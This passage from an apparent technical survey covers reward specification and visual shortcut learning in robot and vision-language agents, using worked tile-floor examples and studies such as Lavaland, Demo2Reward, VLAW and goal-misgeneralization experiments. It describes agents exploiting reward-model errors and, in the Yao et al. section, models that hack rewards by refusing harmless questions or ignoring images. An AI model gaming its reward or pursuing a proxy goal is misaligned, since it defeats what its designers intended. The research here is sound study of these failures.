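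The robot has to choose a route on the 100-tile floor without knowing which of the two penalties the speaker meant. If it averages them, the three routes earn −10, −7.5 and −8, and it still takes the 6-step route over the wet tile. If it scores each route by the worse of its two results, the totals are −10, −9 and −8, and it takes the dry route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plan by the worst case because averaging discards the uncertainty that the method worked out.

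The robot can take the worst case over a whole route or separately at each step, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists both options. A route with one dry red tile and one wet grey tile loses 3 points under either penalty, so it loses 3 by the first method. It loses 6 by the second, which scores each tile under whichever penalty is worse for it. The step-by-step method was much more robust in the 2017 experiments, probably because the researchers had only a limited sample of the possible rewards.

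### The lava experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland, where the robot should reach a target quickly, stay off grass and avoid lava. The designer's training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, so the stated reward didn't cover lava. On the test maps, 5% of the cells were lava. They measured how often a robot entered at least one lava cell.

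In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for each type of terrain, including lava. A robot that took the stated reward literally could drive through lava if that was the shortest route. A robot that used inverse reward design inferred that any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so it couldn't rely on the stated weight and drove round the lava.

A second version is closer to the problem of red and wet tiles. The robot had two sensors whose terrain readings always matched in training. On the test maps, some cells registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The literal robot headed for these cells if the stated reward used the sensor that registered them as the target. The cautious robot went to a target that registered on both sensors.

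The researchers then replaced the robot's terrain features with 50 raw numbers per cell, whose typical values depended on the terrain. When the designer fitted a reward directly to those numbers, using examples of dirt, grass and target, the cautious robot still avoided lava. All methods did much worse when the designer first trained a classifier to sort cells into the three known types. The classifier had to assign lava to one of those types, and sometimes labeled it "target".

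A reward based on competing captions could have the same weakness, since it can be confident about a surface that fits none of them.

Inverse reward design can also recover only rewards that the robot can represent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if terrain is described by its red, green and blue values, a weighted sum of those values is unlikely to come close to the true reward. For the robot on the tiles, no weighted sum of colour values amounts to "wet". The robot would need a moisture sensor, or at least camera features that pick up shine.

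### When caution stops useful work

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things. The researchers raise this objection themselves, giving the example of a giant pot of gold that a cautious robot would never approach. A more ordinary case is a room whose only door has a blue mat in front of it. If the robot has never seen blue floor and gives it the worst plausible weight, it may never leave the room.

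The robot's caution depends partly on what it compares its options with. If the starting position is worth zero under every possible reward, staying there is safe, and the robot stays whenever the alternatives are uncertain enough. The researchers also tried setting the zero point at the average features of the behaviour seen in training, which makes the robot fall back on something like its usual routes. This worked best in Lavaland, where the test maps usually still had a route like those in training. It wouldn't help with the blue mat, because no familiar route leads out of the room.

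Their main reply to the objection is that the robot should use its uncertainty to decide what to ask. One question about the blue mat would resolve that uncertainty, but a robot that took its reward literally would have no reason to ask it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this approach by having the designer compare different reward functions. The reply seems good for a grid with four types of terrain, but nearly everything in camera images is new in some respect, so a robot using them would also need a way to tell which differences are worth asking about. The Lavaland experiments involved no human designers, and the researchers left having the robot ask questions to later work.

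### What agents did with vision-language rewards

Even when the description is good, agents can also exploit a reward model's errors in judging whether it has been met. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reported that agents trained on rewards from such models did no better than agents rewarded only for exploring, and attributed this to false positives.

Newer models have the same problem. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot arm had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. At every step, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL judged whether the task was complete, and its answer was the robot's only reward. The predicted reward rose during training, but across five runs the robot never completed the task.

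The model wrongly accepted only 5.3% of demonstration clips in which the task was unfinished, an error rate that gave little sign of such a complete failure. But it also accepted only 0.6% of clips in which the nut was on the peg, so on this evidence an unfinished attempt was more likely to earn a reward than a finished one.

Gumbsch and colleagues' remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction before training starts. It takes a few demonstrations, usually three, and cuts each into clips that start at the beginning and end at different moments. Each clip has a label for whether the task is complete at its end. A second vision-language model sees some of the first model's mistakes and proposes a new instruction, which replaces the old one if it scores better. The score is

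$$\text{share of incomplete clips rejected} + 0.01 \times \text{share of complete clips accepted}$$

An instruction that led the model to reject everything would score 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. To avoid getting stuck on such an instruction, the researchers repeat the search ten times, with 100 rewrites each time, and keep the best result.

| Task | Incomplete clips accepted, before → after | Complete clips accepted, before → after |
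|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place a can | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Put a nut on a peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |
| Fit a square nut | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |

The zeros are probably optimistic, because the method used these same clips to choose the instruction. Still, robots trained with the rewritten instructions did better, including on the square nut, where the model now missed over 90% of the completed clips. For a real robot putting a lid on a pot, the success rate after about 100 attempts was 20% higher than with the original instruction, and about as high as with a hand-written test of the lid's position.

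Some of the new instructions introduced their own proxies. The instruction for pushing a mug under a coffee machine required "a small green dot" near the spout, probably a marker drawn by the simulator. One version for closing a box required the box to be off the table, which has nothing to do with whether it is closed. Another instruction mentioned a "red stick" that was actually blue. These details matched the labels in three demonstrations but could fail in a different scene, and the researchers warn that the method may overfit if visual conditions change.

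### Requiring a more confident "yes"

A simpler way to reduce false positives is to accept only confident answers. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, train a robot partly on imagined attempts, which a video-generating model produces. A smaller Qwen3-VL model, fine-tuned on real attempts, picks out the successful ones for the robot to imitate. Its plain yes-or-no answers were too generous, so the researchers accepted an attempt only if the probability of "yes" was above 0.8. They compared the two rules on 40 attempts that they had labelled by hand:

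| | Plain yes or no | "Yes" above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted (of 22) | 15 | 10 |
| Failures accepted (of 18) | 8 | 2 |
| Share of accepted attempts that succeeded | 65% | 83% |
| All attempts judged correctly | 63% | 65% |

The threshold hardly changed overall accuracy. It mostly reduced false positives while missing more successes. This is preferable here because the robot would imitate any accepted failures, but it can do without the discarded successes since imagined attempts are easy to generate. Guo and colleagues generated 500 per task in each round. At the rates in the table, the plain answers would accept about 288 of them, including 100 failures, and the threshold would accept 150, including 25 failures.

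After two rounds, the robot's average success rate over five real tasks rose from 46.0% to 86.8%, compared with 75.2% for training only on successful real attempts. The researchers did not train a robot without the threshold, so we don't know how much it contributed. Imitating a filtered set of attempts also gives a robot fewer chances to find the reward model's mistakes than thousands of steps of reinforcement learning would.

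For a penalty, the robot can exploit missed red tiles, so the threshold has to be lowered instead of raised. The program should apply the penalty even at a fairly low probability of red, perhaps 0.2. The robot will then make more unnecessary detours.

### When the check works but measures the wrong thing

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a failure closer to that of the wet grey tile. They trained question-answering models to respond to questions about images, refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones. They compared three rewards:

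- The first depended only on whether the model refused. For borderline questions, a refusal earned 2 points and an answer 0.5.
- The second reduced the reward for refusing and added points for using words from a reference answer.
- The third also added points for naming things in the image, from a list prepared in advance, and took off points for words found in neither the list nor the reference answer.

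A much larger model, which took no part in this training, judged the results. It counted a response as hacking if, for example, it refused a harmless question or ignored the image. These are the shares of hacking on questions that were clearly harmless or clearly dangerous:

| Model size (parameters) | Refusal only | With reference words | With image words too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
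| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked the reward less often, but hacking occurred at every model size. When borderline questions were included, the smallest model's hacking rate under the first reward rose to 48.1%. The researchers also examined separately the responses that earned more reward than the same model's responses before reinforcement learning. In several settings, hacking was more common among these than among responses in general, which suggests that training was creating new failures as well as preserving old ones.

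Adding points for image words made the results worse at every size. Naming objects is a proxy for looking at the image, just as redness is a proxy for water. The program could match words reliably, but a model can name a knife in the picture without using the picture to answer the question.

On a separate set of chart questions, Yao and colleagues had a large vision-language model judge whether each answer relied on the image. Adding that judgement to the reward lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that a visual check helps only if it is reliable. This is plausible, but the two comparisons used different tasks as well as different checks, and the improvement was small. All the trained models and the judge also came from the same family, so they may share the same weaknesses.

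### Which remedy closes which gap

Thresholds and rewritten instructions make the reward model better at judging the described condition. On the 100-tile floor, they could help a program find all 14 red tiles. But a perfect detector of red would still miss the one wet grey tile and penalise five dry red ones. Demonstrations labelled by whether the robot got wet could reveal the problem, but only if one of them crossed the wet grey tile. If all three demonstrations avoid it, "red" and "wet" fit the labels equally well.

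A richer description gets closer to the goal. If a person writes "Stay off the red floor because it's wet", they explain what the colour stands for, and a vision-language model could then look for puddles and shine on tiles of any colour. Shine is still a proxy, since polished dry floor also shines and a thin film of water may not show up on camera. The person can also list exceptions ("and the grey tile by the sink"), but only those they have noticed.

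The most direct remedy is to check the outcome with something the reward doesn't use, such as a moisture sensor on the wheels or a person who looks at them after a trip. Checking a trained robot also reveals the problem sooner than checking one that moves at random. A random robot is on the wet grey tile for only about one step in 100, while a trained robot that has settled on the route through the tile gets wet on its first trip. Skalse and colleagues similarly recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a safe setting, then validating the policy before deployment. For the robot, that means test trips between many starting points and goals, because each pair may have its own exception.

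The designer could bring the reward much closer to the goal by adding the moisture reading. But the robot could then learn to exploit the sensor's faults, for example by crossing puddles too fast for the sensor to register them, so someone would still need to look at the wheels.

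## Visual shortcuts that agents learn

A robot can learn the wrong thing even when its reward is right in every training run. If the red tiles are always in the bottom row during training, for example, the robot may learn to follow the wall one row up instead of looking for red. Its mistake only shows in a room where the red tiles are one row higher. Here each step costs 1 point and each red tile costs 3:

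```
.  .  .  .  .
.  R  R  .  .
S  .  .  .  G
```

| What the robot learned | What it does in the new room | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid red tiles | Drives straight along the bottom row | −4 |
| Follow the wall, one row up | Drives over both red tiles | −12 |
| Nothing that works here | Circles near the start for 100 steps | −100 |

The robot in the second row relies on a visual shortcut, a cue that predicts success in training but stops doing so when it no longer appears with the intended cue. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues an unintended goal. The robot in the third row has instead lost its skill. A shortcut can lead to either result, since a robot that steers by a wall may get lost in a room without one.

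*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) emphasises that this can happen even when the designer's specification is correct. Unlike reward hacking, it lowers the reward as written. The wall-following robot scores −12 in the new room, where −4 was possible, so anyone who computed its reward there would notice the problem.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if an agent plans with a biased idea of what is rewarding, improving its predictions can make things worse, because it pursues the wrong goal more effectively.

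### Cheese in the corner

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. They define it by two conditions. The agent's reward in the new setting is low, and its path $\tau$ is better explained as the work of an agent pursuing some reward than as the output of a policy that isn't optimizing anything:

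$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau)$$

In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to find cheese in randomly generated mazes, always with the cheese in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese to random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. It had learned to navigate new mazes, but during training, reaching the cheese and reaching the corner had always earned the same reward.

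The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner during training. Agents did better as the region grew, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. In another game, CoinRun, the coin normally sits at the right-hand end of the level. Placing it at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced this reliance on location. The comparison is loose because the games differ, but a few examples that clearly separate the object from its usual location may help more than small variations in every level.

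Randomly varying the training levels isn't always enough to stop an agent from learning a shortcut. If the cheese is in the corner in 99% of mazes, an agent that always goes to the corner loses only about 1% of the average reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead trains agents to minimize their worst-case *regret*, the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward the agent gets. The rare mazes then matter because an agent that always goes to the corner loses almost all the reward there. In grid worlds, agents trained this way were more robust than those trained on randomly varied levels, although the methods didn't always find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret.

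Langosco and colleagues also tested two purely visual cues. They trained an agent to reach a randomly placed yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out cases where it had to cross the red line to get there. This is goal misgeneralization if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines, but not if the designer wanted it to seek yellow things.

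### Which yellow did the agents learn?

The yellow-gem result looks like a preference for colour over shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents to find out what caused the result and evaluated them on more than 10 million episodes.

They first found a problem with the original test. The game shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line disappear about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. An agent can't choose a red line that isn't in its image, so the 89% is weaker evidence than it seems. The line and the gem were also slightly different shades of yellow.

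Their simplified version always uses a 5 × 5 maze with no dead ends, so the agent can reach either object without crossing the other. The objects have pure colours, with each channel at either 0 or 255. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which made it practical to repeat the training 100 times. They changed only the *random seed*, which sets the network's starting weights and the mazes it trains on.

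The researchers tested each agent on 1,000 new mazes. They measured skill by the average number of steps to reach an object, which was about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random. They measured preference by which object the agent reached first. Because an agent heading for one object steps on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, they counted 80% as a full preference.

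With textured backgrounds, most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. But when the line was green instead, many of the same agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. When the line was blue, some agents lost much of their skill.

The pixel values suggest why. These are the values on a plain black background, which the researchers used for a second group of 100 agents:

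| | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black background | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yellow line or gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |
| Blue line | 0 | 0 | 255 |

A yellow line differs from the background in the red and green channels but not in the blue channel, where both are 0. An agent can therefore learn to find the line through the red channel, the green channel or both, and all three methods earn the same reward in training.

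Suppose an agent trained on a yellow line uses only the green channel. A green line looks identical to the yellow one, while a yellow gem has the right brightness but the wrong shape. The agent chooses the green line over the gem, so it appears to choose by shape. Given a red line and a yellow gem, the same agent detects only the gem, so it appears to choose by colour. An agent that uses only the red channel would choose the gem in the first case and the red line in the second.

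The agents trained on black backgrounds mostly fit this account. When they chose between a red and a green line, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests they used both channels. Agents that favoured the green line over the red one also tended to favour the yellow gem over the red line ($R^2 = 0.56$).

One agent preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about both shape and colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. They expected no ambiguity, because the line is visible in only one colour channel. But when these agents chose between a yellow line and a red gem, they again split about evenly, which the researchers couldn't explain. These agents stepped on green and blue lines less often than they would by accident, perhaps because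 they treated the lines as walls. A yellow line contains green, so some of the agents may have avoided it for the same reason.

The last group was 512 agents trained to reach a white line, which is visible in all three color channels. The researchers gave them 11 pairs of objects to choose between. Two agents had no preference between white and yellow lines, as if they ignored the blue channel. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue. Only one of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while keeping its full skill. If 1 in 512 is the true rate, a designer who trained 100 agents would have an 18% chance of seeing such an agent.

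An agent trained to find yellow things may therefore have a very different idea of yellow from the person who described them. The same could happen with red floors. Suppose a training room has only red and grey tiles, and compare two policies that both avoid every red tile there:

| Tile | Red, green, blue | Avoids red readings above 160 | Avoids green readings below 80 | A person calls it red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
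| Red | 200, 40, 40 | Avoids | Avoids | Yes |
| Grey | 120, 120, 120 | Crosses | Crosses | No |
| White | 230, 230, 230 | Avoids | Crosses | No |
| Black | 20, 20, 20 | Crosses | Avoids | No |
| Red, in shadow | 100, 20, 20 | Crosses | Avoids | Yes |

An agent with the first policy would drive through water in a dark corner, while one with the second would not cross a black doormat. The two policies earn identical rewards in training, and the random seed could determine which one an agent learns.

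### Do networks prefer colour to shape?

Some evidence supports a general preference for colour. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) trained image classifiers on pictures in which any one of several cues was enough to give the right answer, then tested which cue each network had used. On a collection of simple drawn shapes, every type of network relied mostly on colour. Networks can also rely on surface texture. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) shows a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks classify as an elephant.

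Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour for agents in mazes. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a blue diamond, trained some of them again on a different goal, and tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects. Crosses had the strongest influence on what agents pursued in new mazes, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. The preference also depended on the training object. An agent trained on a red cross mostly pursued other crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mostly pursued other red things.

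Their model of these preferences gives each feature a strength, and training on an object raises the value of other objects more when they share its stronger features. In a simplified version where "cross" has a strength of 3 and "red" a strength of 1, training on a red cross gives a blue cross 3/4 of the red cross's value and a red ring 1/4. The full model also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. It predicted which object an agent would choose more often in about 88% of pairs, excluding near-ties.

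Image size may explain part of the disagreement with the original maze result. Brown and Young's agents received 128 × 128 pixel images of an 8 × 8 maze, so each square was roughly 16 pixels across. In the largest of the original mazes, a square was two or three pixels across, too small to show much of a shape. Brown and Young's agents also didn't face the ambiguity of yellow, because the colors used were pure red and blue, which each occupy a single channel. However, Brown and Young trained only one agent per training sequence, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results show that the choice of seed can matter a lot.

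Backgrounds matter too. Red and green test lines gave very different results on the textured backgrounds, which are unevenly spread across the three channels, but most of that difference disappeared on black or grey backgrounds. A designer therefore can't assume that a network will favour colour over shape, or the reverse, because this depends on what stands out in the images and sometimes on luck.

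Retraining an agent on a better goal may not erase what it learned from the first. When Brown and Young trained an agent on a blue diamond and then on a red cross, it learned to pursive crosses but still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, such as red, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new feature. Likewise, a robot that has learned to steer by the wall might keep doing so after some training in a second room, especially if the wall is still a useful guide there.

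### Finding the fridge by the colour of the wall

In *Language-Based Augmentation to Address Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation*, Hoftijzer, Burghouts and Spreeuwers (2024) tested a visual shortcut in more realistic rooms. A simulated robot had to find an object, such as a fridge or a bed, using only a colour camera. Every training house had a kitchen with red walls, a bedroom with green walls and a living room with blue walls. The researchers gave the houses identical furniture and no windows or wall decorations, so that only the wall colours would change in the tests.

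The robot earned points for getting closer to the object than it had been before, lost 0.01 per step, and earned 10 for success, which meant stopping within a metre of the object with the object in view. The reward had no term for colour. The policy received each image through a fixed CLIP image encoder and trained in 20 houses.

The researchers tested the robot in five new layouts and varied the number of rooms with changed wall colours, making 1,080 attempts for each number. The robot succeeded 68% of the time with the usual colours, but only 30% when they changed the colour of just the room containing the object.

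When the robot was looking for a fridge, it did worse if the red walls had moved to the bedroom than if no room had red walls. It also gave up sooner, which fits a robot that goes straight to the red room and stops when it doesn't find a fridge. With no red room, it explored more of the house. In one example, a robot that should have searched the bedroom went to a living room with green walls and stopped when it saw the sofa.

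For their remedy, the researchers use CLIP to encode "a photo of a blue wall" and the same sentence for red and green, then add the difference between two of them to the image embedding:

$$I' = I + \alpha\,(T_i - T_j)$$

Here $I$ is the image's embedding, $T_i$ and $T_j$ are the embeddings of two wall descriptions, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the change, set to 50. Adding "blue wall" minus "green wall" to an image of a green bedroom should give something like a blue bedroom. Three colours give six differences, and the program picks one at random at each step. This makes wall colour an unreliable guide during training, without changing the simulator.

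The method needed a different version of the policy, which was weaker to begin with:

| | Usual wall colours | Colour of the object's room changed |
|---|---|---|
| Success, standard training | 45% | 14% |
| Success, with language-based changes | 39% | 30% |

The method lowered the success rate by 6 percentage points in familiar houses but more than doubled it when the colour changed. Training took 90 hours of processor time instead of 88.

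The changes probably don't produce convincing pictures of repainted rooms. Only two of the six differences subtract the wall's actual colour, so in a green room the program often adds something like "blue minus red". The method may work mainly by adding noise to the parts of the embedding that represent wall colour. It also requires the designer to know about the shortcut and describe it in words. Hoftijzer and colleagues acknowledge that randomly repainting the walls could solve a problem this simple in a simulator that is easy to modify.

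### Robots that ignore the instruction

Visual shortcuts also affect *vision-language-action models*, which are robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually build them by training a vision-language model to imitate recorded demonstrations. These policies typically follow the shortcut instead of the instruction, so they aren't a direct test of agents trained on a reward. But they show that a policy can learn the wrong cue even when it is built on a model with broad knowledge of images and words.

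Often the scene alone reveals the task. *LangForce* (2026) describes a policy trained without any instructions that succeeded on 44.6% of attempts across 24 household tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of policy with instructions. If the robot puts away the mug every time one is on the table, it can learn to do so without using the words. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) found that such policies repeat familiar behaviour when given a different but feasible instruction in the same scene.

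Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ManipScope*, measured whether policies follow instructions by starting a simulated robot from exactly the same position several times, each time naming a different object. Ten of the twelve policies they tested followed every instruction on 3.9% of 1,000 starting positions. A program that chose objects without using the instruction would succeed on 16%. The policies could do worse because a policy that always picks the same object can never follow all the instructions. An agent based on GPT-6, which controlled the robot through software tools, succeeded on 88%, so the instructions were clear enough. Two policies trained on the same demonstrations did follow instructions about colour, so the training data don't make the failure inevitable.

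A colour word can become a cue for a movement. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) trained policies on scenes where "red" went with a downward movement, then tested them with the red object at the top. One policy, GR00T-N1.6, chose the correct object in 5% of attempts, whether the instruction named red or blue. Guessing would have given 50%, so the policy was consistently moving the wrong way. It chose correctly in 100% of attempts when the instruction said "top" or "bottom", so it had apparently learned to treat "red" as a cue to move down.

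*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) used background colour as the misleading cue. A simulated robot had to put a cube on a blue mat to its left or a red mat to its right. In training, the background was always brown for the left-hand task and white for the right-hand one. The researchers then swapped the backgrounds and recorded whether the robot followed the instruction or the background.

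They also tested a remedy, *task scrubbing*. A small classifier tries to identify the task from the policy's representation of the image, and training continually alters that representation to make the classifier fail. The background then becomes a less stable guide than the instruction. The table shows results with swapped backgrounds, without and with scrubbing:

| Policy | Did the instructed task | Attempted the task that matched the background |
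|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 5% → 86% | 0% → 0% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 0% → 83% | 100% → 0% |
| SmolVLA-VLM | 0% → 45% | 100% → 0% |
| π0 | 0% → 62% | 100% → 0% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 39% | 100% → 39% |

Without scrubbing, four of the five policies followed the background every time. SmolVLA never did, but it also rarely completed the instructed task, so its failure looks more like a loss of skill than a wrong goal. All five would have looked much the same judged by success rate alone.

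The choice of vision-language model also made a large difference. SmolVLA-V1 differs from SmolVLA only in using an earlier version of the underlying model. A model's general ability didn't predict whether a policy built on it would resist the shortcut. In a separate test with camera angle as the cue, a policy built on the model with the best average benchmark scores did badly.

The researchers repeated the experiment on a real robot that had to place a cup to the left or right. When only the cup's colour was misleading, SmolVLA-V1 followed the colour in 17.5% of attempts. When a blue towel in the background was misleading too, it followed the cues in 100%. Scrubbing reduced both figures to zero. However, the researchers chose how strongly to scrub partly by checking results on swapped cues, so the choice would be harder for a designer who doesn't know which cues to swap.

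Changing the demonstrations can also remove a shortcut. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, trained π0 on a real robot arm with one object filmed from one camera position and another object filmed from a second. When they swapped the positions, the robot succeeded 20% of the time. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, raised this to 75% and removed the shortcut behaviour they had observed.

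They explain this with a measure of how much the camera position reveals about the task, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. For two collections of demonstrations that share no tasks or camera positions, it is

$$\frac{4}{C + 4}$$

where $C$ is the total variety within the collections, measured in bits. With one task and one position in each, $C$ is 0 and the position reveals the task completely. With two equally common tasks and two equally common positions in each, combined freely, $C$ is 4 and the measure falls to 0.5. Variety helps only if it is independent of the task. When the researchers used ten camera positions but gave each task its own, success on the swapped test fell to zero. Likewise, a designer who repaints the training room for every new route gives the robot another way to recognise the route.

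Another approach is to train the policy to predict what will happen next in a form that leaves out the camera angle, lighting and background. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, tested this on a real robot whose training data paired each target colour with a particular camera position. When they swapped the pairings, the new method followed the instruction 80.2% of the time, compared with 29.7% for the basic policy. A version that represented the present instead of predicting the future did about as well, so the improvement on this test seems to have come from removing the visual details. The researchers warn that removing too much can hurt, because a background that is irrelevant in one task may matter in another.

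Further training doesn't necessarily remove a shortcut. *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that had to pack hand soap. After online training, a policy first trained on standard demonstrations still knocked over or dropped the soap in 12 of 20 trials, and in 6 of those it then packed chewing gum, which the instruction didn't mention. A policy first trained on the researchers' alternative data packed the wrong item in 3 of 20 trials before online training and in none afterwards.

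## How language rewards and visual shortcuts affect each other

Better wording can't stop an agent from learning a visual shortcut if the shortcut and the intended cue always appear together in training. Suppose the red tiles are always in the bottom row, and the wall beside them is always red too. One policy avoids red tiles, and another keeps one row away from the red wall. Both drive the same route in every training room, so they pass through the same states $s_1, \dots, s_T$. Their totals are therefore equal under any reward function $R$:

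$$J_R(\text{avoid red tiles}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(s_t) = J_R(\text{avoid red wall})$$

This is true whether the reward comes from CLIP scores, hand-written code or a human judge. Changing the sentence to "stay off the red floor, whatever colour the walls are" might change the rewards, but the two policies would still receive equal rewards.

The equation doesn't predict which policy the agent learns. That depends on things like how easily the network picks up each cue, or the random seed, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek found with coloured lines. A different reward can also affect the result indirectly by changing what the agent tries during training, but it can't give one finished policy more reward than the other.

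Language can break the tie between the tiles and the wall in two ways. A program can compute the language reward in rooms where the two differ, or it can use the words to change which features the learner relies on.

### One sentence, two rooms

Suppose the red tiles in the earlier room are one row higher, but the red wall is in the same place. The agent still loses 1 point per step and 3 per tile classified as red. One reward model classifies the tiles correctly, while another makes a binding error and penalises the two tiles beside the red wall, whatever their colour.

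| Training room | Reward model | Avoid red tiles | Avoid red wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual room | Either | −6 | −6 |
| Red tiles moved | Judges the tiles correctly | −4 | −12 |
| Red tiles moved | Penalises tiles beside the red wall | −10 | −6 |

If the robot trains only in the usual room, avoiding red tiles and following the visual shortcut earn the same reward, even with a perfect reward model. If it also trains in the changed room with a correct reward model, avoiding red tiles earns 8 points more there, so training favors it.

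The faulty reward model relies on the same shortcut as the robot, so the changed room does harm by giving the robot 4 more points for avoiding the wall. A designer who checks the trained robot with the same reward model will also miss the problem, because the robot scores −6 in both the usual room and the changed one, even though it drives over two red tiles in the changed room.

Varying the training rooms, the standard remedy for shortcuts, depends on the reward being right in the unusual rooms. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* makes this assumption explicitly. It calls a training level "distinguishing" if pursuing the wrong goal there can reduce the agent's reward. Suppose rewards are scaled from 0 to 1, a share $\alpha$ of training levels are distinguishing, and training stops at any policy whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The paper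 proves that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training can stop at a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere.

The paper's experiments suggest how common distinguishing levels, where the cheese is not in its usual place, need to be in training. When the cheese was usually in the corner of a maze, agents trained on randomly drawn levels kept going to the corner until about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. When the cheese usually sat on a dish, 1% was enough. Methods that favour high-regret levels worked in the corner mazes at 1%. One of them worked even when the original training levels included no distinguishing ones, provided it could edit levels to create them.

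These methods could backfire if the language reward is faulty. They look for rooms where the agent earns much less reward than it could, and a robot that behaves correctly appears to fall short in this way wherever the reward model is wrong. In the last row of the table, for example, the robot that avoids red tiles earns −10 when −6 was possible. The program might therefore collect rooms that trigger the reward model's errors and train the robot on them. The experiments used exact rewards, so they don't show how serious this problem would be.

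### Words that change which features count

*Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (Hill, Clark and colleagues, 2017) shows that an agent's other vocabulary can determine whether it takes an ambiguous word to mean a colour or a shape. The agent received camera images of a simulated room with two objects and a one-word instruction. It earned 10 points for bumping into the right object and lost 10 for bumping into the wrong one. Some words were deliberately ambiguous. "Dax", for example, always referred to a black pencil, and the agent never saw black things or pencils in any other context.

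The researchers then gave the agent the instruction "dax" with a choice between a blue pencil and a black fork. Agents that had also learned eight colour words chose by colour, whether or not they had learned eight shape words too. Only agents that had learned 20 shape words and no colour words chose by shape.

The reward for "dax" was the same in all three groups and never distinguished black from pencil. The difference between the groups came from other words, for which colour and shape varied independently. Similarly, a robot that only saw red floors with red walls might still learn to look at floors if it also trained on "stay off the green floor" and "stay off the blue floor" in rooms with varied walls. But Hill and colleagues used the simulator's own reward. They also reported the best 5 of 16 copies of each agent, so typical agents may have been less consistent.

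Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, use language more directly. (IRL is inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a reward function from demonstrations.) In their task, a robot arm hands over a coffee mug near a person, a table and a laptop. A person gives a few demonstrations with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". GPT-4o then marks which of the 19 numbers that describe the scene matter for the instruction. Training adds random noise to each of the other numbers in turn, and penalises the reward model if its output changes:

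$$\text{penalty} = \sum_{j\ \text{irrelevant}} \big|\, r(s^{(j)}) - r(s)\,\big|$$

Here $s^{(j)}$ is the state $s$ with noise added to its $j$-th number.

Suppose one feature is 1 when the agent stands on a red tile, and another is 1 when it stands in the row beside the red wall. If the two features always match in the demonstrations, a reward of −3 for red fits them just as well as −1.5 for red and −1.5 for the row. Now suppose the language model marks the row as irrelevant, and noise raises the row feature by 0.4. The first reward doesn't change, but the second falls by 0.6 and incurs a penalty. The noise creates a state in which the two features differ, even though no such room exists.

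The designer doesn't have to know about the shortcut in advance, because the language model marks everything the instruction doesn't depend on. In the study of wall colours and fridges, the designers had to name the misleading walls themselves.

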